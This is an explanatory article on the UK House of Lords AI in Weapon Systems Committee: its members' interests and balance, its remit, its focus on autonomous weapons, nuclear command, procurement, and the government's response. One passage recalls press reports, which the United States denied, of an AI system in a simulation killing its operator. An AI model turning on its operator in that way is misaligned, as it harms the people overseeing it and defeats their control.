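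Members of the Lords must register their outside interests and declare any relevant ones when they speak. An interest does not stop them from sitting on a committee. In the April 2024 debate, Lord Houghton declared that he advised Tadaweb, Whitespace and the large defence manufacturer Thales, all of which had some interest in using AI for defence. In the same speech he urged the minister not to let "undue caution" get in the way of progress.

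Companies like these could gain from faster military adoption of AI. But many former defence chiefs would say the same without being paid to, and Lord Houghton made clear that he was giving his own view and not the committee's. The interest is also less worrying because the other members did not depend on him alone to tell them how commanders think, although he was the only recently retired senior officer among them. They visited the Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood, which runs British operations overseas, and on 7 September they questioned a serving general alongside the minister.

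### The dispute over the committee's balance

When the report came out, Drone Wars UK, which had given evidence to the inquiry, complained that the committee's members all came from the core of the country's political and military establishment. It thought such a committee was never likely to oppose new weapons based on advanced technology. Drone Wars UK repeated the complaint in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), which called the conclusions "hardly radical".

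The committee included former ministers, senior officials and party figures, as almost any Lords committee does, because they fill so much of the House. Its members did not all agree. Lord Hamilton said in April 2024 that he had worried that the committee might turn out "somewhat Luddite" and want to regulate military AI out of existence, and was relieved that it had not. He had signed the report but was "absolutely certain" that states would not agree to tighten international humanitarian law. Lord Clement-Jones wanted states to tighten it, and asked whether the government would support negotiating a legally binding instrument by 2026. Lord Houghton thought that some of the expert witnesses were "technical doom-mongers" and that others made their living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical puzzle.

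Nobody on the committee spoke in that debate for keeping AI out of weapons altogether, but the campaigners were not asking for that either. On 29 June 2023 Lord Hamilton asked two witnesses from the Stop Killer Robots campaign whether they wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons unilaterally. Both said no. Nolan said that they did not want to remove missile defences, and that the main question was whether machines should be able to select human beings as targets. Lord Hamilton conceded that this made his next question "otiose" and said he had taken the campaign's name literally.

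Lord Houghton's account of how the members' thinking changed better supports Drone Wars UK's concern. He said they had been converted to the view that the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulate lethal force remarkably well, and that military professionals had confirmed that humans would nearly always have the final say when a legal or ethical limit was at stake. He may well be right about British practice. But the armed forces are not neutral judges of how well they regulate themselves, and a committee with more members from outside government might have questioned their assurances more closely.

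Drone Wars UK also criticised some members for appearing to have trouble with the technical concepts. Remarks by two members partly supported this. Baroness Hodgson thanked better-informed colleagues for their patience with people like her. Lord Houghton admitted that, after hearing such varied technical evidence, he found it hard to shake off a feeling that the committee was still missing some decisive fact. Taniel Yusef, the other campaign witness at the committee's twelfth public session on 29 June, thought it had not heard enough technological detail.

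The committee heard from plenty of technical witnesses, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics. But it heard three witnesses an hour, so members who needed the basics explained had less time to test the answers. Having an engineer or two among the thirteen members would have helped.

Members without expertise could still spot important problems. On 29 June, Lord Grocott told the witnesses "I am new to this" and said he was astonished that people could not agree on what they were talking about. A specialist might have been too used to the confusion to mention it. The committee later made a definition of autonomous weapons one of its main demands.

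A gap in the committee's knowledge of the industry was harder to excuse. Lord Mitchell told the House in April 2024 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, appeared only in a footnote to the report, and that the committee had not noticed Anduril, a Californian maker of AI weapons. He blamed the speed of events. That explanation is fair for Nvidia, whose value had risen enormously in the meantime, but less convincing for Anduril, which had been in business since 2017.

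Drone Wars UK credited the committee for its scepticism about the supposed advantages of autonomous weapons. It also expected the members' standing in the establishment to make their recommendations hard for the government to sidestep. The government accepted several of them, including more openness about its AI ethics panel, but rejected the calls for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a swift international agreement on them. Lord Houghton was able to keep working on related defence and international issues. According to UK Parliament's *Lord Houghton of Richmond*, he joined the International Relations and Defence Committee on 31 January 2024, exactly a year after the House appointed him to this one.

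## The terms of reference and how the committee read them

On 31 January 2023 the House told the committee "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems" and to make recommendations. The wording almost exactly repeats the title of Lord Clement-Jones's proposal. It does not mention autonomy, armed conflict or the Ministry of Defence, so members could have studied anything from a missile's guidance software to armed robots used by the police.

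The Liaison Committee had been stricter with two of the other inquiries. Lord Patel proposed an inquiry into primary and community care as a whole, but the Liaison Committee confined it to how well the two fit together. Lord Baker's group wanted to examine the case for fundamental reform of English secondary schools, but got an inquiry into the skills pupils need for the digital and green economy. For the weapons inquiry, the Liaison Committee suggested some topics and left the members to narrow the subject.

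### Powers and deadline

The rest of the order is standard. The House of Lords record lists the same powers, word for word, for all four special inquiries of 2023.

The power "to send for persons, papers and records" lets a committee require people to attend and to hand over documents. Committees seldom need to use it, because nearly everyone comes when invited. A Lords committee cannot compel a foreign government or an MP, and most defence ministers are MPs. During the inquiry, newspapers reported that an American AI system had gone wrong in a simulation and killed its operator. Lord Hamilton recalled in the 2024 debate that the committee asked the United States about this and was told that it had never happened (Hansard (2024)). He was not sure he believed the answer, but the committee could take the matter no further.

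The committee had the power to appoint specialist advisers, and it chose Professor Calder and Adrian Weller. Its power to meet outside Westminster covered its visits. The House also allowed it to publish its evidence "if the Committee so wishes", so it could release transcripts during the inquiry and hold back anything sensitive. The House ordered the report to be printed regardless of any adjournment, so that a recess could not delay it.

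The deadline of 30 November 2023 fits the yearly cycle, in which the House approves new subjects in December and appoints the next committees in late January. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023) dates the inquiry from 1 February to 23 November, and the report was published at one minute past midnight on 1 December. The committee still met the deadline, because a committee reports when it agrees its text and orders the printing, and publication can follow days later. The Liaison Committee's report recommending the inquiry, for example, came out nine days after it was agreed.

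By then a new parliamentary session had begun. A session usually lasts about a year, from one state opening of Parliament to the next. The 2022–23 session ended on 26 October 2023 and the King opened the next on 7 November, while the committee was finishing its report. Committees cannot meet between sessions, but the House lets a temporary committee continue in the new session until its deadline. The report is therefore HL Paper 16 of 2023–24, although the committee took its public evidence in the previous session. A general election would have ended the committee, as it does every committee.

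### From nine purposes to six questions

The committee published its call for evidence on 6 March and asked for replies by 10 April. It invited both experts and non-experts to respond, according to Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* (2023). Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) reproduces the call's six questions. The table lists them beside the purposes in Lord Clement-Jones's proposal and the seven topics that the Liaison Committee suggested.

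| Subject | Proposal, September 2022 | Liaison Committee, November 2022 | Call for evidence, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Not a purpose | Not a topic | What is an AWS, and should the UK adopt an operative definition? |
| Risks and benefits | State of the technology; inherent risks of LAWS | State of the technology; benefits and risks of AI in weapons | Challenges, risks, benefits and ethical concerns of AWS |
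| Effect on war | Balance of power between states | Not a topic | Make-up of armed forces and nature of combat |
| Safeguards | Not a separate purpose | Whether the ministry's policy statement is a sufficient safeguard | Technological, legal and procedural safeguards for AWS |
| Existing law of war | Whether it can regulate autonomous weapons | Whether it can regulate weapons that use AI | Whether it is sufficient for AWS, and how to ensure compliance |
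| British policy | Adequacy of the strategy and policy statement | Effectiveness of the strategy | Whether both are sufficient for AWS; comparison with other countries |
| New rules | Progress of treaty talks and the UK's part in them | Reform at home and abroad; progress and barriers | Reforms needed for AWS, and barriers to them |
| Innovation | Whether international limits would hold it back | Balance between innovation and safeguards | No question |
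| Civilian technology | Military risks and exports | Not a topic | No question |
| Public debate | Raising awareness of the ethical issues | Not a topic | No question |

The law of war, British policy and the prospects for new rules appear in all three lists. The Liaison Committee dropped the export of civilian technology with military uses, and the committee did not bring it back. That was a loss, because Lord Clement-Jones had warned that others would misuse software written for peaceful purposes, and a UN official gave the committee much the same warning on 30 March. Leaving out innovation mattered less, because members raised it anyway. In September, Lord Houghton pressed the minister not to let regulation deny the armed forces the advantages of AI.

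The committee's most important addition was its first question, which was about a definition. Lord Clement-Jones had mentioned definitions only in passing, and the Liaison Committee had treated them as background.

The committee also changed the subject of the questions. Lord Clement-Jones had written mostly about autonomous weapons. The Liaison Committee widened this to AI in weapon systems and used the word "autonomous" only once in its seven topics. The AI in Weapon Systems Committee then returned to autonomous weapons, including them in all six of its questions. It did the same in the list of research interests it published for academics. CAPE (2023), a project that connects universities with policymakers, circulated that list.

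### Why autonomous weapons?

AI in weapon systems and autonomous weapons overlap, but neither includes all of the other. A weapon can be highly autonomous without modern AI. Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships against missiles, dates from around 1980 and works within parameters that people have programmed, but it can find and fire at targets by itself once the crew has switched it on. An AI program that searches satellite images, picks out a likely target and suggests a weapon may affect who dies, but it is not an autonomous weapon if an officer decides whether to fire.

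Yasmin Afina of Chatham House raised the problem on 30 March, in the second public session. She advised members to look beyond autonomy to AI in general, which she pointed out was "in line with the committee's mandate". She also advised them to look beyond weapons to software for strategic decisions and for gathering intelligence on targets (House of Lords transcript). Considering AI in general follows the wording of the remit, but including this software goes further. Even so, software that chooses targets is so closely connected to the weapon that it would be odd to leave it out.

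Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) agreed that the wider military use of AI mattered, but confined his own answer to autonomous weapons. He said they were distinct because a machine did at least part of the targeting. Later in the session he called AI too broad and vague a category to help much in making rules. This is a good argument for the committee's choice. The committee had ten months, the UN talks were about autonomous weapons, and Britain had no definition of them.

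Palantir, which sells data software to the armed forces, sided with Afina. It told the committee that focusing on full autonomy would draw attention away from AI that was already helping people to choose targets. Palantir was asking for closer examination of the kind of product it sells, even though it has a commercial reason to present such software as the responsible alternative to autonomous weapons.

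Press reports soon supported Afina and Palantir. By the time the Lords debated the committee's report in April 2024, the press had reported that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza. Baroness Hodgson referred to reports that people considered each target for 20 seconds. A person still approved the strikes, so on most definitions Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, though 20 seconds might well count as the "little" human intervention in the committee's own definition. Lord Clement-Jones asked the minister how the law of war applied to such targeting systems, a question the committee could have put to its witnesses in writing a year earlier.

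The committee did raise the subject on 7 September, when Lord Triesman asked which AI systems the ministry used in targeting. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes replied that most were still in research and development, although commercial tools had helped to find safe places and gatherings of civilians during the evacuation from Sudan (House of Lords transcript). Still, the call for evidence could easily have included a question on AI that recommends targets, and this would have made the report more useful within months.

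Baroness Hodgson told the House that interference with a country's economy or infrastructure can also be a weapon, but "with a limited time to report, we confined our conversations to lethal weapon systems". Lord Houghton regretted that the inquiry had not covered the "grey zone", meaning hostile activity short of open war, such as using AI to spread lies and undermine democracy. He thought such activity was less regulated than the battlefield and a greater threat to the country's way of life.

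He may be right about the threat, but few people would call a disinformation campaign a weapon system, and a committee with two years to work would have had to stretch its remit to include one. The remit did cover lethal weapons used outside war. One witness pointed out that weapons can be used outside armed conflict and that the government includes more than the Ministry of Defence (House of Lords transcript). The committee still chose questions mainly about war and defence policy.

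### Nuclear command and procurement

The committee went beyond its own questions in two areas, one of which was nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. It recommended that the government lead international efforts to prohibit AI in these systems. AI in an early-warning system is not an autonomous weapon, and the proposal, the Liaison Committee's topics and the call for evidence did not mention nuclear weapons.

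In evidence on 30 March, Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions and lead to misunderstandings between nuclear states. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the report, adds that someone could hack an AI tool or tamper with its training data, or that leaders could mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. Lord Lisvane told Army Technology that AI might still help to gather the intelligence behind a decision, but that handing over the decision itself carried too great a risk of escalation. The committee was right to follow the evidence, because nuclear command is part of a weapon system and a mistake there could be far worse than one by a drone.

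Procurement was also missing from all three lists, but became a large part of the inquiry. In PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare*, Lord Lisvane wrote that ministries used to buying frigates over decades would have to cope with technology that changes in months. He opened the minister's session with the subject and declared that he had been clerk of the Commons Defence Committee for six years in the 1980s, when it made much the same criticisms of defence procurement. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, said that a new process had cut the average time to agree a contract from about 240 days to 120. He also admitted that AI specialists might earn half or less of what a private company would pay them.

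This evidence was relevant to the inquiry because rules on safe AI are of little use if the ministry lacks the people to check what it is buying. The committee's call for greater public understanding and a larger role for Parliament reflected Lord Clement-Jones's original aim of raising awareness. On 7 September he asked James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, how the government knew what the public would accept. Cartlidge pointed to elections. Lord Lisvane replied that an election result did not settle every policy that followed, and that it was Parliament's job to scrutinise those policies.

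### How the inquiry ran

The committee planned to hear witnesses from March to July and to finish by November, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords Committee to investigate use of AI-powered weapons systems* (2023). It met on Thursdays, as the Liaison Committee had advised, because rooms were scarce midweek. But the chamber often holds debates on Thursdays, and on 7 September Lord Browne and Lord Houghton left the minister's session for a debate on the armed forces. They were absent when the questions turned to the definition of an autonomous weapon.

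At the first public session, on 23 March, members questioned three lawyers: Noam Lubell of the University of Essex, Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London and Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee (2023) published possible questions beforehand, including who should be held accountable when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Starting with the law made sense because members could then ask technical witnesses whether a machine could do what the law requires.

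At the thirteenth session, the minister, Cartlidge, read out the American definition and called it helpful, but said a very rigid definition could have unintended consequences. Lord Clement-Jones then said he thought NATO had a definition of "autonomous". Cartlidge answered "Pass", although the government had told the Lords in 2021 that it had accepted NATO's wording. By the end of the session he had found the NATO definition and offered to send it.

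Lord Browne asked whether a weapon could pass an Article 36 review if even its makers did not understand how its AI worked. An Article 36 review is the legal check that a state makes on a new weapon under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Lincoln said that the ministry had to understand how a weapon operated and show that it was reliable, but he did not answer yes or no, and he offered to write with more detail. UK Parliament published a letter from Cartlidge to Lord Lisvane on 16 November, a week before the inquiry closed.

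Members also visited Cambridge, Scotland and the military headquarters at Northwood. Lord Houghton said at the minister's session that he hoped the Northwood visit would teach them more about how the armed forces regulate AI on operations. By the end, the committee had plenty of evidence on autonomous weapons but less on the other uses of AI within its remit.

### The report, the reply and what came after

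The report contains 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. Lord Lisvane reduced them to four priorities for the government: lead international work on regulating autonomous weapons, including a ban on AI in nuclear command; adopt an operational definition; ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life; and make procurement fit for AI.

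The government replied on 21 February 2024, almost three weeks after the usual two-month deadline (UK Government's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024)). It accepted that people must control these weapons and answer for their use, and that nuclear weapons must stay under human control. It rejected a definition and a swift international agreement, and declined to exclude AI from nuclear command altogether.

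The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, defended the refusal to define autonomous weapons in the April debate. He said that states that don't respect the law could use a definition in negotiations to restrict states that obey the law. That is a reasonable worry about a treaty, but the committee had asked for definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons for Britain's own use, and Lord Browne said that even a provisional one would help. Other countries would no doubt quote a British definition in negotiations, but the United States had published its own and was still negotiating. Cartlidge had told the committee that Britain and the United States had cited the American definition in a joint submission to the UN that year.

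The committee had dissolved by the time of the reply. Lord Mitchell told the House that he had "pushed hard" for a formal review mechanism to keep the report up to date, and that the government had ignored the request. He asked Lord Minto to suggest a way of keeping the subject under review. Lord Minto promised to publish new governance and reporting arrangements that year, but did not offer a standing review of the report.

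The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's page lists nothing later than the government's reply and related letters. It shows no follow-up by the Liaison Committee, but that committee would normally publish one on its own page. It is unclear whether the UK had adopted a definition by late 2026. The last firm answer is Lord Minto's refusal, three months before Labour came to power. In the same debate, Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, said the lack of an agreed definition must make discussions with allies and industry harder, and asked whether the ministry would consider an agreed framework instead.
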